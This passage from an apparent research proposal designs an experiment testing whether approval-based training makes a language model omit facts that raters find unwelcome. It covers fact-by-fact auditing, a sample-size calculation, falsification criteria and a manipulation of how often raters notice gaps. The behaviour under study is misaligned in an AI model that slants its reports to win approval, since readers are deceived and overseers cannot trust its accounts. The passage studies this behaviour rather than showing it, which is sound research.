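After training, people who had taken no part in the rating would check each summary against the list of key facts and mark each fact as reported, falsified or missing. If the second copy leaves out 15% of facts for the reader who finds them unwelcome and 10% of the same facts for the reader who welcomes them, while the untrained model leaves out 10% for both, approval has changed what the model omits. Detecting this difference with the usual standards of 5% significance and 80% power would take about 680 facts in each group, and more in practice because facts from the same document are not independent. The results would count against the argument if the second copy left out welcome and unwelcome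 facts equally often, or if its false statements increased more than its omissions.

The researchers could also control how often raters notice gaps by telling them, for a random share of the summaries, which key fact was missing before they gave a score. They could train separate copies of the model with shares of 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, and use the scores to estimate how much raters lower a score for bad news and for a gap they notice. Before training, they could use those two estimates to calculate the share at which omitting bad news and reporting it would earn the same average score. They could then compare that share with the one at which the model starts to report unwelcome facts again.
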